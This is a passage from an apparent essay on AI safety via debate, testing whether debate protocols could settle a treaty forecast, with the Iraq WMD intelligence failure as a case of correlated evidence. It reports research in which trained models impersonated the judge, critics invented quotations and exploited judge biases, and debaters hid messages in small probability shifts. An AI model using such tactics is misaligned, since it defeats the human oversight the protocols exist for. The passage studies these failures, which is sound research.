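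An AI system could avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI system. At most one will occur, so the others can't be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to address this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. The researchers hope the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting is similar in the game and in the world, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

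The small number of comparable cases also makes it hard to judge advisers by results. Suppose the true risk for treaties of this kind is 27%, and one adviser always says 27% while another always says 40%. The first adviser's Brier score is better by only 0.017 on average, while the difference on a single question varies by about 0.12 by chance. The leaders would need nearly 190 resolved questions before they could expect the better adviser to be ahead by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. They could collect 190 resolved questions about car deliveries and share prices within months, but each comparable treaty would take five years to score.

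## Whether strategic questions have enough independent evidence

An adviser with a good record doesn't have to give any argument. The other two views both depend on robust arguments, but they disagree about how often one is available. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified by a robust argument. The newer rules of debate help an honest debater only if it can make its argument robust, and the best-known way to do that is to find many independent pieces of evidence for each claim.

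### Replacing one judgement with a vote

Brown-Cohen and colleagues described this method in the 2025 version of their paper. Every argument in a debate eventually rests on judgements that a person has to make, such as whether a photograph shows a cooling plant. They call a question s-supported if, for each of these judgements, there are s other questions that each give the right answer with high probability, whatever the answers to the rest are. The last condition makes the evidence independent, because it requires that if one piece is misleading, the others are still as trustworthy as before.

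The debater then replaces each judgement with a majority vote among the s answers. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to show how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

Suppose a step of the treaty forecast has nine independent pieces of evidence, each wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least five of them are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00003

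C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces of evidence out of nine. The vote therefore fails about 3 times in 100,000. If each step in an eight-step chain rests on one such piece, the chain has a 34% chance of containing an error. With nine pieces per step, the chance is about 0.03%, which easily meets the 2025 definition of stability.

An honest debater would need 72 independent pieces of evidence, nine for each of eight steps, and more if the evidence is weaker. If each piece is right only two-thirds of the time, a majority vote of nine is wrong 14% of the time, and each step needs about 135 pieces to be as reliable as it would be with nine stronger ones.

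The corrected rules of 2026 do not reward independent evidence, because their definition of stability allows for errors that are related in the worst possible way. Overturning a step with nine favourable pieces of evidence takes five errors, so the step has a sensitivity of 9/5, or 1.8. Eight such steps have a sensitivity of 14.4, which is worse than the 8 of the bare chain. Under these rules, an honest debater does better to find nine pieces of evidence that each bear on the whole conclusion, which gives a sensitivity of only 1.8. But the judge must first accept that a majority of the nine settles the question, and majority rule is reliable only if the pieces are independent.

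The protocol does not test whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the debaters or the judge must establish independence by other means, and that safety then depends on it. Normally, an unstable argument only prevents an honest debater from winning. A vote is riskier because the debate then settles whether most of the nine pieces support the step, not whether the step is true. If the pieces share an error, most of them can support a false step, and a dishonest debater can win even if the protocol works perfectly.

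### What a shared error does

Statisticians have a simple way to measure the damage. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity with the same typical error, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r. If the variance of one source's error is σ², the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent sources it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

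m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Sources | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.3 provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more sources cannot raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper limits on how precise such a set can be.

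The formula applies to averages, but votes have the same problem. Suppose that each of the nine pieces of evidence is still wrong 5% of the time, but that in 2% of cases a single cause, such as a successful deception, makes all nine wrong together. The vote then fails slightly more than 2% of the time, about 600 times as often as before. Adding more pieces can't bring the failure rate below 2%. A judge who looked at any one piece would notice no difference, because each is as accurate as before.

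### A hundred reports from one man

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no significant stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Two official inquiries examined what had gone wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published a report in 2005 that includes a *Case Study* of Iraq.

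The estimate is relevant because it was a strategic judgement that seemed to rest on many separate pieces of evidence, and because investigators later traced that evidence to its origins. It was a human error that had nothing to do with AI debate. Some informants lied, but nobody designed the whole argument to defeat an opponent.

One of the estimate's most alarming claims was that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The estimate attributed this claim to multiple sources, but almost all the evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let American officers interview him. According to the WMD Commission, an American defence agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each.

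The three other sources were weak too. The CIA and a foreign service had concluded that one of them was a fabricator. The defence agency issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, which ended up in the estimate five months later. Another source took back his story in October 2003. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and decided he had made his story up. He had described a fatal accident at a production site in 1998, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time.

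The roughly 103 reports on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons programme came from only four people. About a hundred came from one defector, Curveball, and one of the other three sources was a known fabricator. If Curveball was lying about the whole programme, his reports were all wrong for the same reason, so together they were worth about as much as a single report.

The new debate rules would not have exposed this. Suppose a debater had argued that the mobile facilities existed because most of 103 reports were true. Overturning that majority would take 52 false reports, so the argument's sensitivity is just under 2, well within a limit of 4. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the opponent would then have drawn a report at random, almost certainly one of Curveball's. In prover-estimator debate, the debater who made the argument would have chosen the report. Either way, the judge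 would have had to decide whether the report was true. CIA analysts had already assessed Curveball's reports in much the same way and found his descriptions detailed and technically plausible.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a check that scientists use when they combine many studies, in which they leave out each study in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. Leaving out any one of the 103 reports would not have changed the conclusion, even though about 97% of them came from a single source, Curveball. The check works only if the person running it knows which reports came from the same source and leaves them out together.

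Intelligence about uranium had the same weakness. The estimate's claim that Niger planned to send uranium to Iraq relied mainly on three reports from a foreign intelligence service, and the CIA later concluded that all three were based on forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it received them. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had been able to get copies since October 2002 but took months to examine them properly.

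A debate opponent might have done well against this part of the estimate by asking how many people had made the claim and requesting the original document. Both requests are short and can be answered briefly, but the opponent would have needed access to the files. The CIA did not share some of its doubts about Curveball with analysts at other agencies, and the WMD Commission found no evidence that those doubts reached Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the claim to the United Nations.

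### Judgements built on earlier judgements

Pieces of evidence can also share an error when analysts interpret them all using the same earlier conclusion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called one form of this "layering", building an assessment mainly on previous assessments with little new intelligence. The committee accepted that analysts often have to do this, but criticised them for leaving out the uncertainty of the earlier judgements.

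The clearest case was the claim that Iraq had started making chemical weapons again. Satellite images showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at suspected weapons sites. The WMD Commission sets out the reasoning that followed:

1. The trucks meant that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
2. There were so many trucks that Iraq's forces must already have the weapons.
3. For that to be true, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

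If each of the three inferences had an 80% chance of being right, given that the ones before it were right, the conclusion had a 51% chance. But the estimate stated without qualification that production had begun again, and its readers could not see the inferences behind that claim.

The evidence for the first step also looked broader than it was. Analysts had seen suspicious signs at about 11 sites, but these were not 11 independent observations, because all of them depended partly on the same assumption about what the trucks were for. When analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites after the war, they concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and supply work. The trucks could have been there to carry water or fight fires.

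A second error affected many of the sites at once. Analysts thought activity had increased starting in March 2002, but the United States had expanded its satellite coverage of suspected sites that same month. Much of the apparent increase may have come from the additional images. Many analysts didn't know the coverage had changed.

Confidence about one weapons programme also made analysts more confident about another. A chemical weapons specialist told the commission that he and his colleagues had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. That inference is reasonable, but it meant that Curveball's fabrications supported two conclusions that readers would have taken as separate.

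The strongest link was the shared belief that Iraq had these weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that analysts tended to dismiss informants who denied the programmes as liars or poorly informed, and to value those who confirmed them. If agencies filter reports this way, agreement among the remaining reports is weak evidence about Iraq's weapons, because those reports would have agreed whether or not the weapons existed.

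The estimate's analysts were mostly trying to get the right answer. A dishonest debater could create the same structure on purpose, without stating any false probabilities, by quoting one source through several documents or by citing an earlier forecast as if it were new evidence.

### Which questions leave separate traces

Some strategic questions offer several lines of evidence. A large data centre needs chips, a building and a lot of electricity, so satellite images, trade records and power use could each reveal one. These sources also tend to fail for unrelated reasons. Cloud can hide a building from a satellite, a clerk can mislabel a shipment, and a site with its own generator may not appear in public grid records.

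But none of these three lines of evidence shows what the computers are doing. If the site is an ordinary commercial data centre, all three will have supported the same wrong conclusion. The same problem arose in Iraq, where much of the suspicious equipment also had civilian or conventional military uses. Iraq's secrecy about its purchases was poor evidence too. Analysts thought Iraq would have no reason to hide legitimate imports, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence notes that it regularly used front companies for those as well, partly because the official procedure was slow.

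Intentions leave far fewer traces. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop weapons work and destroy stocks. The WMD Commission thought that doubts would have remained even if the United States had recruited one of them. B's decision to cheat, the first step of the treaty forecast, would leave similarly few traces. A debater could cite fifty speeches by B's leaders, but they would not be independent evidence, because the same few people would have approved all of them.

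Perhaps three of the treaty's eight steps (obtaining the chips, building the site and powering it) could each have nine fairly independent pieces of evidence. The other five depend mostly on intentions, on B's skill at hiding, or on how AI research will develop. If the judgement on each step is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error across all eight is 34%. Using a vote to make the first three judgements almost certain lowers that chance only to 23%.

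This supports Barnes and Christiano's pessimism about long forecasts, though the new rules could still work on narrower questions. Whether a province contains a large undeclared data centre may well have a robust answer, but whether B will gain a decisive hidden lead within five years probably doesn't, at least until B has done enough to leave traces.

### How deception links the evidence

Even separate physical traces stop being independent when someone is trying to hide them all. The WMD Commission notes that Iraq, like many countries that want weapons of mass destruction, knew what American satellites could see and took steps to avoid being seen. A government that hides a building from satellites is likely to disguise its purchases and falsify its electricity records too.

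Suppose B has a secret site, and A has four ways to find it: images, trade records, power use and an informant. There is an even chance that B hides the site carelessly, in which case each method has a 70% chance of finding it. Otherwise B runs a coordinated deception, and each method has a 20% chance. Within each case, the four methods succeed or fail independently.

On average, each method finds the site 45% of the time. A judge who treated the four as independent would calculate that all of them miss it with a probability of 0.55⁴, or about 9%. The true figure is

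0.5 × 0.3⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 21%

If the judge began with an even chance that the site exists, and the methods never give false alarms, four negative results should reduce that chance to about 17%. A judge who assumed the methods were independent would reduce it to 8%. A fifth method would not help much. If a site has gone undetected by all four, B is almost certainly running the coordinated deception, so the fifth method would have about a 21% chance of finding it, compared with its usual 45%.

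A debater who wants A's leaders to sign the treaty can exploit this by presenting every sensor that found nothing as another independent piece of evidence. The opponent's best reply is probably to point out, in one sentence, that all of these results rely on the same assumption, that B has not deceived A. The judge then has to decide how likely a coordinated deception is, and more negative results won't settle that.

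A can reduce the correlation by choosing evidence that different parties control. B may be able to falsify its own electricity records, but it would have to corrupt someone else to change a foreign chip manufacturer's sales records, and A controls the images from its own satellites. To hide the site, B would have to succeed at several separate deceptions, and one failure could expose it. Three records from separate sources like these would therefore be much stronger evidence than ten from B's own ministries.

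Analysts can also be too quick to suspect deception. A satellite image showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to mislead American intelligence. When United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraq's skill at hiding things. Both findings were evidence against the estimate, but the analysts' theory that Iraq was deceiving them could explain either one.

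Probability theory limits how far such explanations can go. Again assuming no false alarms, a search is certain to find nothing if there is no hidden programme, and it can't be more likely to find nothing if there is one. An empty search can therefore lower the probability of a hidden programme or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The reduction may be tiny if the programme would be very well hidden. If a debater says that an empty site makes a secret programme *more* likely, the judge can reject that argument without knowing anything about the site.

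Deception can also make a country look more dangerous than it is. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted relief from sanctions but also needed to appear strong at home and abroad. He destroyed his weapons stocks but kept obstructing the inspectors. Several kinds of evidence suggested that he still had the weapons, and his behaviour was a common cause of error in all of them. A's leaders therefore can't assume that any deception by B would hide a programme, because B might be pretending to have a secret lead.

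### Whether a judge can recognise independence

Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open problem whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately judge if they are independent. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested several ways of asking people how closely two quantities are related. Experience with the quantities and training in the method each improved people's estimates somewhat, and averaging one person's answers from several methods could also help. These results are mildly encouraging, but the people in the study were not facing a debater who wanted them to get it wrong.

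The debaters could also argue about whether the sources are independent, a possibility Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. This debate would favor the side claiming that nine sources are linked, which only has to name the link, such as a shared informant or a forged document. The other side has to rule out every common cause that could mislead five or more of the sources. That list has no obvious end, so an honest debater may be unable to complete it even when all nine sources are independent.

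A dishonest debater has the opposite advantage when it knows about a link between sources that its opponent does not. It can present the nine sources as separate and challenge the opponent to find a connection. The opponent may suspect one, perhaps because the reports agree too closely, but be unable to identify it. The argument would then be obfuscated in a new way, because the flaw would lie in the relationship between the pieces of evidence, and each piece could appear sound when inspected alone.

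Judges can make this harder by asking where each piece of evidence came from before they hear its content. A list of who first observed each fact, how the information reached the debater and who could have altered it on the way would have shown Curveball's hundred reports as a single entry. For the treaty, most entries about chips and electricity would probably trace back to different sources, but many about B's intentions would trace back to B's leaders, who would know that A was listening.

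## Whether debaters and judges can settle the single steps

A list of sources can show that a hundred reports all came from one man, but somebody still has to decide whether each step of the forecast holds. The theorems behind the newer rules of debate assume that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly, that the two debaters know roughly the same things, and that a human judgement settles the last claim. These assumptions are fairly easy to accept for arithmetic but much harder for the treaty forecast.

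### A prover that knows every answer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument provable if the prover has one strategy that correctly answers the original question, every subclaim, and every small question at the bottom that a person would judge. Besides knowing the conclusion, the honest prover has to recognise which of the estimator's probabilities is furthest from the truth.

If the treaty argument splits into eight parts at each of three levels, it contains 585 claims (1 + 8 + 64 + 512). If its errors are independent, an adviser that is right about each claim 99% of the time gets all 585 right in only 0.3% of cases. A few wrong answers might do little harm in practice, but the guarantee no longer applies.

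Many of the claims are also about the future, so the debaters have to state them as minimum probabilities, such as "there is at least an 80% chance that B will cheat."

### What makes a probability correct

A judge can accept or reject a claim about a single step's probability, but the outcome will barely show whether the judge was right. Suppose one debater gives a step a probability of 0.85, the other gives it 0.90, and the judge starts out undecided between them. If the step happens, the judge should become about 51% confident in 0.90, since the two probabilities are so close. If the step fails, the judge should become 60% confident in 0.85.

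The judge's choice improves only slowly as the number of cases grows. The table is for a judge who sees the outcomes of several similar, independent cases and picks whichever figure fits them better.

| Similar cases | Chance that the judge picks the right figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 86% |
| 470 | 95% |

Even with 200 cases, the judge picks the wrong figure about one time in seven. A dishonest debater can make the test harder by splitting the steps. The judge needs about 240 cases to tell the right figure of 0.85 from an exaggerated 0.917 with 95% reliability. If the debater first splits the step into two equally likely parts, the judge needs about 470 cases to test one of them.

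Later steps are even harder to settle, because their probabilities apply only if the earlier steps have happened. By the adviser's own figures, there is a 38% chance that the first six steps all happen. Otherwise, nobody would ever observe whether the site escapes detection by A's intelligence services, as the seventh step describes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in doubly-efficient debate by using the share of people who would say yes. In the case of the treaty, however, that share measures only opinion.

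The correct probability could instead be the best estimate that the available evidence supports. This is probably the most useful meaning for a forecast, but it makes the answer depend on who knows what. Suppose the public evidence gives B an 85% chance of powering its site unnoticed, and A's intelligence services have intercepted a message that reveals whether B has its own generators. If B has them, which is 75% likely, the chance rises to 95%. If not, it falls to 55%. A debater who has not read the message is correct to say 85%, and one who has read it is correct to say 95% or 55%, depending on its contents.

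### Debaters with different knowledge

In the proofs for prover-estimator debate, both debaters can draw on the same set of abilities. This formalizes Irving's condition, given in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, that the two should be similar systems. The proofs build the estimator's strategy by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, and an estimator without the prover's abilities can't copy that strategy.

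The intercepted message shows how much a difference in knowledge can matter. Suppose the prover has read it, the estimator has not, and the judge will see it before deciding whether B's chance is at least 80%. The estimator can do no better than give that claim a probability of 75%. The prover knows the answer, so it gains 0.25 points when the claim is true and 0.75 when it is false, or 0.375 on average. That is 24 times the 1/64 that the rules guarantee an honest prover for a flat list of eight steps. A prover defending a wrong forecast would also average 0.375, so its score would no longer indicate whether it was honest.

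Governments may want to hire AI advisers from two rival companies to make collusion less likely, but one adviser is then more likely to know more than the other. Copies of one system, however, may be poor critics of each other because they share the same errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper on using AI systems for safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' errors more correlated than people's.

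Secret information causes less trouble when only the judge lacks it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which debate worked better than advice from a single expert when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Each debater could presumably use the text to correct the other. If only one debater has the text, the other may not know what to object to.

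A's leaders could therefore give both debaters the same classified file and choose a judge cleared to read the disputed passages. They can't do this with secrets that only B holds. Neither debater gains an advantage from those secrets, but the prover can't answer subclaims that depend on them, so the rules no longer guarantee that an honest prover will win.

### Errors that judges share

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* models human judgement as a fixed yes-or-no answer to every question, which both debaters and the judge can look up. Real judges make mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes do depends on whether they are random.

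If each judge has a 57.6% chance of answering a question correctly and the judges err independently, a majority of 115 judges is right about 95% of the time. If the question touches a common prejudice that lowers each judge's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 14% of the time, and adding more judges makes the result worse.

Charlie Steiner, the commenter who asked Irving about biased judges, described how a prover could exploit such a bias. If people always find gloomy claims improbable, the prover can word its subclaims accordingly and choose which one to debate. The estimator could try to predict people's answers, but those answers may be inconsistent with each other. If they are, the estimator loses either for disagreeing with the judge at the end or for contradicting itself along the way.

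Irving replied that safety depends on two separate questions. The first is whether an imaginary debate that follows every branch and asks a person about every end claim would give a safe result, even with small errors. The second is whether training on ordinary debates, which follow only one branch, produces nearly the same result. A bias that people share can make the imaginary debate unsafe. He was especially worried about debates on AI safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. Officials who have spent years negotiating a treaty may be just as optimistic about B's compliance.

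UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. The opponent may overrule the human answers to a small share of questions, so the other debater wins only if its argument would still hold with that many errors. This again favours arguments with more evidence than they need over chains of steps, which fail if the opponent can overrule even one step.

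The remedy also requires a limit on people's error rate, which depends on the questions they get. People might err on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most of their disputes toward questions in that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly argues that in AI research, training pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

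A reader asked how to measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise the assumed error rate until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method would produce a usable system but no evidence that the assumed rate is high enough.

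### How well people and AI systems judge debates

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and several AI models as judges. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

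Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate therefore seems to correct false beliefs in a way that a single adviser doesn't, but 57.6% is still close to what guessing would achieve.

When groups of judges voted after the debate, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from the debate. Confidence was also informative, since judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgements were that confident.

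The AI judges were less consistent. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose after debate from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant drop) and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to about 48%. These models are well behind the best current ones, and the researchers chose them to be weaker than the debaters. Still, developers can't ask people to judge millions of training debates, so they need AI judges that reliably become more accurate after a debate.

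Larger AI panels do not solve this problem. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from using seven AI judges instead of three. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), five copies of a small model scored only slightly higher as a panel than one copy did alone (48.2% against 46.3%), because the copies made the same mistakes. Using different models may help more than adding judges. When Carro and colleagues' panels of seven were made up of different models, discussion raised their score from 58% to 64%.

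AI judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 settings, these mistakes made up at least 70% of the judges' errors. A prover with a bad forecast could benefit from this tendency on every step.

Some of the earlier evidence in favour of human judges may be misleading. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and most officials would have little of it to begin with when judging claims about a secret AI programme.

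### Persuasion without better evidence

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side deliberately exploits the judges' weaknesses, which nobody did in the study by Carro and colleagues. They wrote AI debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies, or put helpful information first, and left the opponent's text unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

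The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is an average across both sides, so a debater could gain from these styles while defending a false accusation. The experiment was too small to show which of the four styles worked. Liu and colleagues had also kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a style chosen without such testing might have less effect. A debater in training would receive similar feedback from its judge and could learn which styles work.

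In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

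The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

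These were one-sided conversations about policy questions, most of which have no right answer, so they don't show how often a judge would be misled when an equally capable opponent replies. But an obfuscated argument also consists of many plausible claims, and a debater that doesn't care about accuracy can produce them more easily than an honest one. Strictly limiting the length of each turn would be an easy precaution. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a judge gives a verdict long before then.

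### Accurate enough to win

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still come away with other beliefs that a debater wanted to plant. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that has another aim besides winning. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also suggests its maintenance was neglected, which is not the question being debated.

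In doubly-efficient debate, a debater can provably shift each probability it reports by a small amount, in a direction that depends on a hidden message, and still win almost as often. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge, but the information they carry adds up over many rounds. In the treaty debate, a debater could correctly defend 27% and still choose its evidence to make A's leaders distrust their own inspectors.

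Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge the average shift over many recent steps as well as the shift in one. Averaging over N steps can detect a shift √N times smaller. This should also help against a chain whose steps are all slightly exaggerated. Telling 0.85 from 0.917 takes about 240 cases for a single step, but if all eight steps are exaggerated in the same direction, about 30 cases per step are enough. Thirty comparable cases per step would still be hard to find for a secret AI programme, and the method gives the judge more work.

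### What the safety case asks of human judges

UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch lists what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Random errors by judges should cancel out over training, so the sketch concentrates on systematic ones. The developer would have to show that human judgements are not too far from the truth in any consistent direction. An AI model would replace the human judges for most of the training, so the developer would also have to show that its judgements do not consistently differ from those people would give. A capable enough model might misrepresent human judgements on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

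UK AISI suggests gathering evidence about people through trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. Good results there might not carry over to other subjects. Without known answers, researchers can only check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show familiar biases. UK AISI also acknowledges that nobody knows how small the errors need to be, and expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

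The sketch covers only questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements. It also assumes that a few mistakes can do little damage, because the developer keeps retraining the system while it is in use. A's decision on the treaty meets neither condition, because the leaders have to make a value judgement about how much risk to accept, and one wrong forecast could be disastrous.

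They could keep that decision for themselves and use debate only for narrower factual questions. For a question such as how much electricity a site draws, they could first test the judges on data centres whose consumption is known. To test the judges on how much risk B's leaders would tolerate, they would have to use past decisions by similar governments, and there are few such decisions.

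## What experiments with AI debaters show

The theorems about debate identify the best strategies for each side, but they don't guarantee that training, in which a model gradually learns to repeat whatever earns more reward, will produce those strategies. Researchers have begun to test whether it does, using reading, mathematics, coding and puzzle tasks where they can check the answers. None of these experiments used geopolitical questions, so applying their results to the treaty forecast takes some inference.

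### Whether models can learn prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou trained small open models from Meta's Llama family on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages of several thousand words. The prover claimed that a certain answer was correct, and the debate moved from subclaim to subclaim as in the original protocol. Larger models then checked the last subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

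Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's reward was mostly below zero and its behaviour hardly changed, so an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the second wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it was given the passage.

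Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not a product of the models' size. Their evidence gives little support for this, and the first limitation they list is that the models were small. The theorems assume a prover that knows the answers to its subclaims, and a model that can't write a relevant subclaim is far from meeting that assumption. The experiment also changed the rewards. The estimator learned from its Brier score, whereas in the protocol it loses whatever the prover gains.

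The experiment shows almost nothing about hidden flaws, because the argument trees were shallow and Guan and Hou had no measure of obfuscation. They propose getting the basic training to work before testing deep trees with hidden errors. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a second test of prover-estimator debate, or any test of the simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The simpler rules may well make honest play easier to learn, but that is still a prediction.

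### Whether debate training improves answers

Simpler forms of debate are easier to train. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had models debate copies of themselves. In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported a much larger experiment on competition mathematics. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weaker model as judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and it decided only whether the final answer was right. The table gives the solutions' highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

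| What the reward was based on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critic attacked the solution | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers beat training on the judge's verdicts by 4.7 points. Adding a critic closed 2.1 points of that gap, or about 45%.

The critic's effect after the peak matters more than those two points. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic but fell without one, as the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and anyone training a system on five-year forecasts would have no answer key for years.

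The experiment also gives some reason to think rewards can overcome dishonest instructions. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton told the model to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a fairly mild test because they did not try it on a model that had learned to mislead.

The experiment is weaker evidence about long arguments with hidden flaws. A critic can read a whole mathematics solution and solve the problem itself. If it gets a different answer, that suggests an error, and it can go back to look for it. But it can't calculate whether B will gain a hidden lead. The experiment shows that a critic can stop a model from learning to cheat a judge on problems of this size, which is much easier than finding one false step in an argument too large to check.

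### What critics learn

These gains depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's attacks grew longer, it won almost every debate, and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton then required critiques to be 50 to 150 words long, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning.

Even with the limit, the critics did not review solutions honestly. They pointed out steps the solution had really skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems and demanded in capital letters that the judge reject the answer. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because attacking them earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to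 the critic offset much of the damage.

A word limit could hinder the critic in a debate over a forecast. The critic can state a base rate in 150 words, but might need many more to explain that the evidence for three steps comes from the same informants and how much that should change the overall probability. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may keep the critic from explaining subtle flaws.

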